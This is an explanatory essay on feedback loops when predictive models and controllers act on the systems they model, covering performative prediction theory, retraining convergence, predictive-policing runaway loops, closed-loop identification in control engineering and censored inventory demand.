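# Feedback loops and systemic risk when AI systems act on the systems they model

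## How a controller comes to learn from its own effects

A data feedback loop occurs when a model's actions change the data from which the model, or a later version of it, learns. Such loops arise where people use a predictive program to act on the thing it predicts. For example, when a program that forecasts a shop's sales also decides how much stock the shop holds, its forecasts limit what customers can buy. When large electricity users switch off in response to a forecast of peak demand, the peak moves. If the owners later retrain the program on the new records, it learns partly from its own influence. Such a loop may cause problems for only one firm or hospital ward, but where many programs act on the same grid or market, their combined reactions can put the whole system at risk.

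*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If staff give a high-scoring patient fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the record will show every warning sign but no dangerous drop in blood pressure.

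Suppose that, of 100 patients the model rates as high-risk, 60 would have a crisis without extra treatment and 20 would have one with it. The model's estimate of 60% was accurate until staff acted on it. With treatment, the log shows only 20 crises per 100 patients, so the estimate looks three times too high, even though the alarms helped prevent 40 crises. After retraining on the new log, the model rates similar patients at 20%. If the alarm sounds only above 30%, it no longer sounds for these patients, staff don't give the extra treatment, and 60 in 100 have a crisis. The next version, trained on those records, sounds the alarm again.

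Balcarcel and colleagues offer the sepsis alarm as an illustration, not as a case from a named hospital. On a real ward the swing would probably be smaller, because doctors treat many patients without waiting for an alarm. The mechanism only requires a prediction that changes what people do in time to affect the outcome. An oil-price forecast can do this, unlike a rain forecast. In another of their examples, news of a predicted $20 rise sets off immediate buying, which pushes the price past the forecast. The causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts is called performativity, and it has its own mathematical theory.

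### Thermostats and ageing patients

A thermostat also works in a loop. It switches the heating on when it reads a low temperature and off once the heating has raised that temperature, but its rule stays the same. In a data feedback loop, the readings also change the rule. A hospital alarm that is never retrained is closer to the thermostat. Its use still changes what happens to patients, and its measured accuracy may still fall, but the same measurements will always produce the same score.

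Models also become outdated for reasons unrelated to their use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, list several from medicine, where populations grow older, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they measure and record data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls changes in the data from such outside sources "intrinsic drift" and changes that a model induces "performative drift". Both can occur in the same system. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast an ageing population, which no model caused, with a triage program that alters the pattern of patient arrivals.

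The difference matters because the usual remedy for stale data is to retrain on fresh data. This works reasonably well when the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if the model caused the change, the fresh data include its effects, and retraining can start the swing described above. A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which kind of change has occurred.

### Where a loop can close

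*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by where a decision affects the process that produced it. In that process, a person with certain real characteristics enters the pool of cases, and an organisation measures some of those characteristics as features. A model trained on earlier cases makes a prediction from the features, a decision follows, and someone later records an outcome. Pagan and colleagues identified five places where the decision can affect this process, and checked their classification against 24 papers.

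A system can change which people it gets data from. Speech-recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, some of whom stop using them, which leaves the products with even less of their speech to learn from. Pagan and colleagues simulated this effect on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in a particular item than the other. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and each replacement came from one of the two groups with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. A warehouse may lose customers the same way if those who find the shelf empty shop elsewhere and its log does not record them.

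A decision can also change individuals themselves, or only their measured features. A news recommender may shift a reader's opinions, or it may leave the reader's interests intact and change only how long they spend on each topic, because it chose what to put on the screen. A factory that installs batteries to avoid peak charges has become a different kind of electricity user. When a trading program buys a share and then treats the higher price as a new signal, the measurement has changed but the company has not. People sometimes distort measurements on purpose. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a patient exaggerates their symptoms because they know that high-risk patients get extra follow-up care. Pagan and colleagues concede that researchers often blur the line between real and measured change.

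The loop most familiar to warehouse operators is the one in which a model's decisions affect its own training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and a stocking program learns about demand only up to the stock on hand. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) explains this with a sales log. If four units sell and some are left over, demand was four, but if four sell and the shelf is empty, demand was at least four. The ordering decision therefore limits how much demand the log can show. This particular loop does not occur if new cases enter the training data regardless of the decision, however often the owners retrain the model.

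Finally, a system can change the outcome that gets recorded. A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The sepsis alarm has the opposite effect, making the outcome it predicts less likely. Forecasts also affect the electricity peak in Texas, where large users pay for the transmission network according to their consumption at the moments of highest total demand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, report that the timing of the peak has become harder to forecast since 2024, because more users and batteries react to the expected peak and so affect when it falls. An effect on outcomes becomes a loop only when someone uses those outcomes again, for instance to retrain or test the model.

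Several of these loops can run together, and lending can involve all five. Which ones exist in a given case depends on what the decision causes, and inspecting the software does not reveal that. The scheme works best as a list of causal questions to ask about a deployment, and it does not measure how strong any loop is.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

Feedback loops either enlarge an initial change or error (reinforcing loops) or counteract it (balancing loops). Balcarcel and colleagues give an example of a reinforcing loop. A hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, as predicted by a model. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. The model is then retrained on records in which such patients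 never received ECMO, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for them.

A milder version occurs in warehouses. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes a "spiral-down" effect in which a stockout hides part of the demand, so the estimate of demand drops and the program orders less, which causes more stockouts. The paper calls the full spiral unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in and correct the forecast. That objection is fair, but it weakens as people leave more of the ordering to software.

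Engineers also call reinforcing loops positive feedback and balancing loops negative feedback. These terms don't describe whether a loop's effects are good or bad. The ECMO loop is positive but leads to deaths, and the sepsis loop is negative although it begins when a crisis is averted. Some papers use "negative" for any loop with a bad result, as Pagan and colleagues complain, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

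Whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing does not determine whether the system settles. Reinforcement guarantees instability only in linear systems, where the response stays proportional to the input. In other systems, a reinforcing loop can reach a limit, as when the predicted survival drops to zero and can fall no further. Balancing loops can overshoot indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues imagine two large electricity users who must each place all their consumption in one of two periods, and who pay for what they use in whichever period is the peak. If both start in the earlier period, that is the peak, so both move to the later one. The later period is then the peak, and both have reason to move back.

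### From one loop to systemic risk

The two electricity users never exchange a message, but each affects the other through the grid. Software engineers had described this kind of link a decade earlier. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience with live systems at Google to warn of two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Adding some randomness to its choices, or setting aside data it cannot influence, reduces the problem. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. In the paper's example, two investment firms run separate stock-prediction models, and an improvement or a bug in one model changes the bids of the other. Neither firm would find the loop by inspecting its own code. The paper does not count such cases, but it explains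 why they are easy to miss, especially when models are updated infrequently and the effect builds up slowly.

Systemic risk is the risk that linked failures disable a large part of a system, not only one component or user. The idea comes from finance, where one bank's collapse can bring down others. *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025) applies it to areas such as cybersecurity and the climate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that interactions between AI systems can produce such a failure even when each system works exactly as designed.

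The EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A stock-ordering program would fall outside that definition even if every warehouse in Europe ran it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this contradicts decades of research on finance, which looked for the danger in interactions rather than in the properties of single components. Their criticism seems right for feedback loops.

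A local loop can grow into a system-wide failure when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, a situation called monoculture. Errors then occur everywhere at once instead of cancelling out. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model whose bias carries over into hiring, lending and content moderation. They note that separate models trained on similar data can also fail together.

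Shared signals have a similar effect even when the programs differ. Zhang and colleagues simulated large electricity users on a Texas peak day who all cut their consumption in the intervals a forecaster had ranked as likely peaks. When everyone followed a ranking based on ordinary demand, the original peak fell and new peaks rose in nearby intervals. Results were better when some users followed that ranking and others followed a forecaster who allowed for the reaction than when all users relied on a single source. In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) found extreme peaks in a simulation of households whose storage systems all responded to the same live price.

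In a tightly coupled system, links are so fast or rigid that a disturbance spreads before people can intervene. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the sociologist Charles Perrow's book, describes tight coupling as the absence of slack and buffers. Software can become tightly coupled by accident. Sculley and colleagues describe teams that feed another team's predictions into their own system without telling that team. A change to the original model, even an improvement, can then disrupt programs its makers didn't know existed.

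The programs in these examples vary enormously in sophistication, but all of them are controllers. A controller is a person or program that observes a system and acts on it to reach a goal, a sense close to the one in STAMP, Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. Thermostats, trading programs and AI agents built on language models all qualify. A forecast qualifies only in combination with someone who acts on it, such as the nurse. Many of the controllers that researchers have studied are simple optimisers. The warehouse policy of Chen and colleagues is a lookup table that gives an order for each period and stock level. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the electricity users who follow a peak forecast use a fixed rule to decide when to shut down. A loop therefore does not require advanced AI, and results from such programs do not show how an agent able to reason about the loop would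 behave.

Evidence about these different controllers comes from several kinds of work. Mathematicians can prove when repeated retraining settles, provided people react as the proofs assume. Simulations show that a mechanism can cause a failure, but the modeller chooses the reactions. Experiments use real people or machines, usually on a small scale. Records of deployed systems show what happened in practice but rarely what would have happened without the model. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure in detail without learning how common such failures are. Hazard analysts look for failures that have not happened yet, so they have no frequency to report.

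## Mathematics of retraining on data the model has changed

Economists worried about forecasts that change their own targets long before anyone retrained a computer model. Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928) that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off reactions that made it wrong. For instance, if a respected institute predicts a wheat shortage, farmers plant more wheat and prevent the shortage. Morgenstern compared this problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to outguess the other.

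In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which people react to, and asked whether a public forecast can change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election polls. All three concluded that it can if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

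*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), explains that Simon's argument can be made with a simple drawing. The bottom edge of a square shows the vote share a pollster might publish, from 0 to 100%, and the left edge shows the share the candidate then receives. Forecast and result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A second line, running from the left edge to the right edge, shows the result for every possible forecast. If this line has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that value comes true.

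This proves that a correct forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding it requires knowing the whole response line, including how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

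### Retraining by trial and error

The owners of a forecasting program rarely know how the outcome responds to the forecast, so they retrain the program instead. Whether retraining leads to the correct forecast depends on how strongly the outcome responds.

Suppose a model forecasts a single number, and the average outcome is 10 plus *s* times the forecast. If its error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the forecast with the smallest average error is the average of the outcomes it is trained on. Each retraining therefore sets the next forecast to 10 + *s* × the current forecast. The first model, trained on data from before any forecast had an effect, predicts 10.

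| *s* | Successive forecasts | Long run | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.4 | settles at 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | runs away | −50 |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | swings ever wider | about 4.5 |

The correct forecast, where the response line crosses Simon's diagonal, is 10/(1 − *s*). It exists in all three rows, but retraining converges on it only in the top one. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the correct value by *s*. With *s* = 0.5 the distance halves. With *s* = 1.2 or −1.2 it grows by a fifth, and in the negative case the forecast also alternates above and below the correct value. The forecasts therefore settle only when *s* is between −1 and 1, whether the loop is reinforcing (positive *s*) or balancing (negative *s*). At exactly 1 the forecast rises by 10 every round and no correct forecast exists. At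 −1 it alternates between 10 and 0 forever.

A linear response can only be an approximation, because a warehouse forecast that kept growing would eventually reach the building's capacity. The example shows how the forecasts change until a limit like this stops them.

### The convergence theorem

Most models have many parameters and make a separate prediction for each patient or borrower, rather than one forecast for a whole economy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which retraining such a model converges. Its central concept is the distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the data that would result from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which the data is the same whichever model is deployed.

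A stable point is a model that fits best the data its own deployment produces. Retraining it returns the same model, so its owners have no reason to change it. The theorem guarantees that retraining reaches such a point if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between two sets of data by the least average distance over which someone would have to shift the points of one set to turn it into the other.
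- The strong convexity, γ, describes the loss, the number that scores a model's errors. Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss must form a bowl, and γ is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere.
- The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of that bowl can change when the data or the parameters change.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. In the one-number example, the slope of the squared error changes at a rate of 2 in both the forecast and the outcome, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The sensitivity ε is the size of *s*, so the theorem's condition is that the size of *s* is below 1, which matches the boundary found by arithmetic.

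The proof compares two models a distance *d* apart. Sensitivity means that their data differ by at most ε*d*. Smoothness means that the slopes of the two resulting loss functions then differ by at most βε*d* at any given set of parameters. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of its loss function. At the first function's minimum, its own slope is zero, so the second function's slope there is at most βε*d*. Since the second function curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its minimum is at most βε*d*/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, every retraining brings any two different models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting model. When the number is 0.5, ten retrainings remove more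 than 99.9% of the initial distance to that model.

Retraining may never settle if any one of the three conditions fails, as Perdomo and colleagues showed by constructing examples. In one, the loss is a straight slope instead of a bowl, so the best parameter is always at one end of the allowed range, −1 or 1. Deploying the model at either end reverses the slope, so retraining jumps between the two forever, however weakly the model affects the data. The theorem also assumes that each retraining uses the full distribution of the data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues could show only that the model ends up near the stable point, and the number of samples they needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements per case.

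Decisions made by cut-off violate the sensitivity condition. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists because the response line jumps over Simon's diagonal. The sepsis alarm that sounds only above 30% behaves in the same way. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a jump of this kind recorded in Wisconsin's public schools, at the cut-off below which a student's predicted chance of graduating can lead the school to intervene. Many hospitals, schools and lenders act on cut-offs, so this seriously limits where the theorem applies.

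### Stable models, best models and steering

A stable model has the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces, but a different model, once deployed, might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would produce. They illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

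With both parameters of their example set to 0.2, the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A second type of coin favours tails in the same way. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, which is correct because 70% plus a fifth of 25 percentage points is 75%. The average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is wrong, because the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining from 83.3% would give forecasts of 76.7%, then 75.3%, and would soon approach 75%, where the error is higher.

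Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts to separate learning, which means fitting the data as they stand, from steering, which means lowering the error by changing the system that produces the data. If the coin had stayed as it was under the 75% forecast, the exaggerated forecast would have had an error of 0.1944, which is worse than the 75% forecast's. But the exaggerated forecast also changes the coin's odds, which lowers the error by 0.0111, more than the worse fit raised it. A video platform could do something similar by showing viewers more of whatever makes their tastes predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this to market power, because only a platform with a strong hold on its users can change their behaviour much. The mathematics shows that steering can lower a model's error, but finding out how often this happens requires experiments with people,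 buildings and AI agents.

The two kinds of model also differ in how easily their owners can check them. To test for stability, owners collect current data, fit the best model to them and see whether it beats the one in use. But those data don't show how a model they never deployed would have performed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare a stable point to an echo chamber.

The distinction between stable and optimal models matters little when the model's influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most proportional to the sensitivity. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, once the sensitivity exceeds half of γ/β, the only stable model has the highest error of all possible models. The convergence theorem holds up to γ/β, so in this example retraining converges to that model whenever the sensitivity is between these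 two values.

The 1954 question about correct public forecasts has a similar answer. Perdomo (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an efficient algorithm can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause, even where the response jumps, if it may choose partly at random. In the cut-off example, it could choose at random between forecasts just below and just above one half. Outcomes would then average one half, as forecast, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell a 0 from a 1. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass every such test of validity while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the largest error of any available forecasts.

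Even the optimal model is optimal only by the loss its owners chose. In the ECMO example, a low predicted chance of survival led staff to withhold the treatment, and every patient with a prediction of 0% died. Those predictions had zero error, so no model could do better under a loss that measures only prediction error, not deaths.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

In the convergence theorem, the new data accurately represent what happens under the deployed model. Police records often don't, because officers discover crimes only where they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn of coloured balls, a standard model in probability theory, to study programs that send patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime.

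One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of black balls is therefore both B's share of recorded crimes and the probability that the officer patrols B on a given day.

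If crime is equally common in both areas, each area's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws, so no one can tell from the records that the crime rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final division of patrols, from none in A to all in A, is equally likely.

If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, with probability 1. When patrols are split evenly, 11 of every 21 new records come from B, about 52%. Once B gets 52% of patrols, it supplies nearly 55% of new records. B's share of each batch of records is larger than its share of the patrols that produced them, so its share of patrols keeps growing until A has none. A then produces no new records that could contradict the decision to stay away.

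Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding each area's records in proportion to its share of patrols. Suppose crime is equally common in areas A and B, but A gets 90% of the patrols and so produces nine records for each one from B. The police drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. For every ten records collected, an average of 0.9 then remains from each area, which reflects the equal crime rates. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. The method works only while both areas get some patrols, because weighting can't replace records that were never collected.

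Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on data for Oakland, California, using estimated drug use as the true crime rate. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 57% of patrols. It received all of them in the plain urn model and about the right share with the correction. Crimes that residents report also help, because they enter the records wherever the officers are. When reports and discoveries carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer but still too high. They also simulated a year of patrols 300 times with the prediction model of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its allocations varied widely from run to run. After they filtered the input in the same way, without changing the program, the allocations fluctuated around the correct ratio.

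The urn model shows that the records alone can cause a runaway loop, even if officers never misreport anything. It assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues call the second assumption one of their most crucial, and they accept that their correction might fail without it. They also have no records of actual patrols drifting in this way.

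### Memory and several models

Under the distribution map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever its owners deployed before. But listeners on a music platform respond to months of recommendations. Farina and Perdomo describe a version by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) in which each round's data combine the previous round's data with the data the current model would eventually produce.

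In the one-number example, an equal blend stabilizes the forecasts in one of the two cases. With *s* = −1.2, the gradual reaction stops the widening swings, and the forecasts run 10, 4, 4.6 and then settle near 4.5. With *s* = 1.2, they run 10, 16, 22.6, 29.9 and still grow without limit, but more slowly. This kind of memory steadies a balancing loop that overshoots but only slows a reinforcing one, which may make the reinforcing loop harder to notice.

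The strength of the reaction can also vary over time. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that for models with a linear response, the influence of the starting model fades if this strength stays below 1 in absolute value by some margin. Any further changes in the forecasts then come from changes in the world.

Adding more models makes the conditions harder to meet. Suppose two firms forecast the same outcome, and its average is 10 plus 0.6 times each firm's forecast. Either firm alone would settle at 25. Together, starting from the same forecast, they follow the rule for *s* = 1.2 and diverge, although each is well within the limit for a single model. Narang and colleagues (2023) found a general condition for such cases, which Farina and Perdomo restate. The square root of the sum of the squares of each firm's εβ/γ must be below 1. Every additional firm raises the sum.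 An engineer who tests one model alone can therefore find it stable even though the market will be unstable.

### Losses that don't fit and reactions nobody has measured

Many common models fail the theorem's condition on curvature. Farina and Perdomo note that squared error in linear regression and the log loss used for yes-or-no predictions both fail it unless the model's owners add a penalty. Neural networks fail it because their loss surfaces have many dips instead of one bowl. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge with such losses, under a different assumption about how the data respond.

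Hardt's paper proposes a penalty on large predictions as a remedy for strong reinforcing loops. In the one-number example, a penalty of equal weight to the error halves each new forecast. For *s* = 1.2, the next forecast becomes 5 + 0.6 × the current forecast, which settles at 12.5, but the outcome then averages 25, twice the forecast. Hardt shows that the penalised model recovers the right pattern across cases at the wrong scale, as long as the feedback is equally strong for all of them. That may be good enough for ranking videos, but it would leave a warehouse with half the stock it needs. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a heavier penalty can remove the meaningful stable points altogether.

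They also proved that finding a stable model just above the threshold, where plain retraining fails, is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method for that exists. The result holds even for squared error and straight-line responses. Simple algebra still gives the correct forecast for *s* = 1.2 in the table above because the difficulty arises with many parameters confined to a limited range. There is also a threshold at 1 for programs that give a range instead of a single number. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) contains a proof that valid ranges become impossible to guarantee once the sensitivity, measured there by changes in the probability of events, reaches 1.

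Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. The model owner retrains on all past data, then picks at random from all the models trained so far. They proved that this mixture becomes stable on average, regardless of the reaction to it, and that versions of the result hold with memory and with any number of firms. In the cut-off example, the models' forecasts converge to one half, which is also the optimal forecast there.

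This guarantee is much more general than the original theorem, but Farina and Perdomo seem to overstate it when they present it as an explanation of why common learning methods don't produce runaway loops. Their proof requires bounded losses, which in the one-number example means a cap on the forecast. With *s* = 1.2 and a cap of 1,000, a forecast of 1,000 leads to an average outcome of 1,210, and the best permitted forecast for that outcome is again 1,000. The model meets the definition of stable, but only because the loop has pushed the forecast to the cap.

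All these conditions depend on the strength of the reaction, which owners seldom know in advance. Hardt showed how to calculate it from two successive retrainings when the response is linear. If the forecasts run 10, 15 and 17.5, the second step is half the first, so *s* is 0.5 and the owners can go directly to 20. If they run 10, 22 and 36.4, the steps are 12 and 14.4, so *s* is 1.2 and the owners can see early that the forecasts are diverging. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the retrainings. If the outside world also shifted, the ratio reflects both effects, and the owners need other evidence, such as records of deployed systems, to separate them.

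## What a controller cannot learn from its own data

Even accurate and plentiful records can lack the information a controller needs. To choose good actions, it has to know how the system behaves by itself and how much each action changes that behaviour. If the controller always reacts to the same situation in the same way, its records show only the two effects combined. Engineers had this problem when modelling ships, furnaces and paper machines from data recorded while an automatic regulator was running. They call the task closed-loop identification.

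Suppose the state of a system is a single number, such as the gap between a room's temperature and its target. The next state is 0.9 times the current state, plus 0.5 times the action, plus random noise. The action is always minus the state, so a room that is 2 degrees too warm gets an action of −2. The next state is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 times the current one, plus noise, and the 0.4 is all that anyone can learn from the records. A model with 0.5 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.5 also gives 0.4, so it predicts every next state as well as the true model does. More data of this kind would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise, but would not help anyone choose between the two models.

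The false model does no harm until someone uses it to choose a different rule. Suppose the owners want to cancel the state in a single step. They need to choose a gain, which is the number the controller multiplies the state by before reversing its sign. The false model gives a gain of 5, because 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0, but the correct gain is 1.8. In the real system, a gain of 5 multiplies the state by 0.9 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.6 at every step, so a deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.6, then 2.6, then −4.1, and keeps growing.

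Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, gave the general formula for such false pairs and noted that knowing the regulator's gain does not help. However, if the engineers know from physics that the first number is 0.9, they can conclude that the second is 0.5. A delay can also separate the two effects. If each action took one step longer to work, the next state would be 0.9 times the current state minus 0.5 times the previous one, and an ordinary regression would find both numbers. But the engineers must know about the delay beforehand. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that the records alone cannot confirm that a fitted model is correct.

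### The price of variation

The remedy is to vary the actions for reasons unrelated to the state. Two different gains are enough in this example. A gain of 1 multiplies the state by 0.4, and a gain of 1.5 multiplies it by 0.15. Raising the gain by 0.5 lowers the factor by 0.25, so each unit of action moves the state by 0.5. Adding this 0.5 to the 0.4 measured at a gain of 1 gives the other number, 0.9. The controller could also keep its gain of 1 and add a small random amount to each action.

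Persistent excitation is the engineering term for variation in an input that continues over time and is rich enough to estimate every unknown number in a model. Engineers can estimate only one such number from a constant input and two from a sine wave.

Random variation in the controller's actions makes control worse while it lasts. If the random additions are as large as the noise, they raise the variance of the state by 25%, and after 100 steps the owners know the effect of an action to within about 0.1. Additions a tenth as large raise the variance by only 0.25%, but the same precision then takes 10,000 steps, so the total extra variance is the same.

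In the early 1960s the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the term dual control for the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and help the controller learn about it. An ideal dual controller would work out how each possible action affects present performance, what it would reveal, and how much that knowledge would improve later actions. This calculation is too large for all but small problems. Many controllers instead estimate the unknown numbers and act as if the estimates were exact, a shortcut called certainty equivalence. These controllers learn only from variation that happens to occur.

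Deliberate variation can provide useful data with little disruption to the system. Gustavsson and colleagues report two experiments on a 255,000-tonne supertanker in the Indian Ocean. One ran for 78 minutes with no regulator correcting the ship's heading. The other ran for 59 minutes with a simple regulator steering while an extra disturbance moved the rudder. The two resulting models were about equally accurate, although the heading's variance was only a quarter as large with the regulator on.

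Gustavsson and colleagues used calculations on a simple system to derive a rule of thumb, which is to control the process as tightly as present knowledge allows and then add random variation up to the largest acceptable disturbance. They acknowledge that the best possible experiment would require already knowing the system.

### Quiet periods and bursts

An adaptive controller re-estimates the system while running it. When the controller works well, the system stays near its target and the new data contain little variation to learn from. Brian Anderson, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), showed that several widely used estimation methods can then produce bursts, in which a quiet system suddenly swings widely and then settles again.

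The example with the hidden 0.4 shows how a burst can happen. Suppose the controller re-estimates at every step but resets its gain only occasionally. Its estimates can drift from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.1 without making its predictions less accurate. At the next reset it adopts a gain of 5, and the state starts to swing. The swings provide the missing information, because the factor was 0.4 at a gain of 1 and is now −1.6 at a gain of 5. The controller can recover the true values from these two facts. It then chooses a gain of 1.8, and the state settles. If it gradually discards old records, as many adaptive controllers do, the drift can begin again.

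Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found failures that did not correct themselves. They simulated a machine with one slow response and some fast ones, and the controller's model included only the slow one. The target was constant, and a small sine wave disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle into a slight, steady oscillation while one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

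A weaker disturbance only postponed the failure. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadrupled that time. An engineer who watched only the output during a short trial would have approved the controller.

Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, explained the drift in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant target gives enough information to determine only one number, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a line of equally good pairs. Åström suggested monitoring how much the input varies and either adding perturbations or switching off the adaptation when it varies too little.

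Rohrs and colleagues warned that variation does not always help. In another simulation they gave the controller a target that contained a fast sine wave. The target varied enough by the usual measure, but it made the loop unstable because the model left out fast responses that mattered at that frequency. A slightly larger wave at half the frequency caused no instability. These results apply to particular algorithms of the time. Åström credited the dispute with prompting much of the later work on making adaptive controllers more robust.

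### Stock levels that hide demand

A warehouse can also settle on a bad policy without anyone noticing. Suppose daily demand is either 8 or 12 units with equal chance, so the average is 10. A program sets the stock for each day, and unsold units do not carry over. Each new stock level is the average of the sales recorded under the previous one. With 10 units in stock, the warehouse sells 8 on slow days and 10 on busy days, for an average of 9, which becomes the next stock level.

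| Stock, also the sales forecast | Average recorded sales | Average forecast error | Share of demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 8.5 | 8.25 | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| 8.25 | 8.125 | 0.125 | 18.75% |
| 8 (long run) | 8 | 0 | 20% |

Each update halves the stock level's distance to 8, a stable point that further retraining will not change. The forecast error disappears, but a fifth of demand goes unmet. Starting with 20 units in stock delays the decline by only one update. The log then records all demand, but the average is 10, so the next stock level is 10 and the decline begins. Averaging over all past sales instead of the latest ones slows the decline but leads to the same level.

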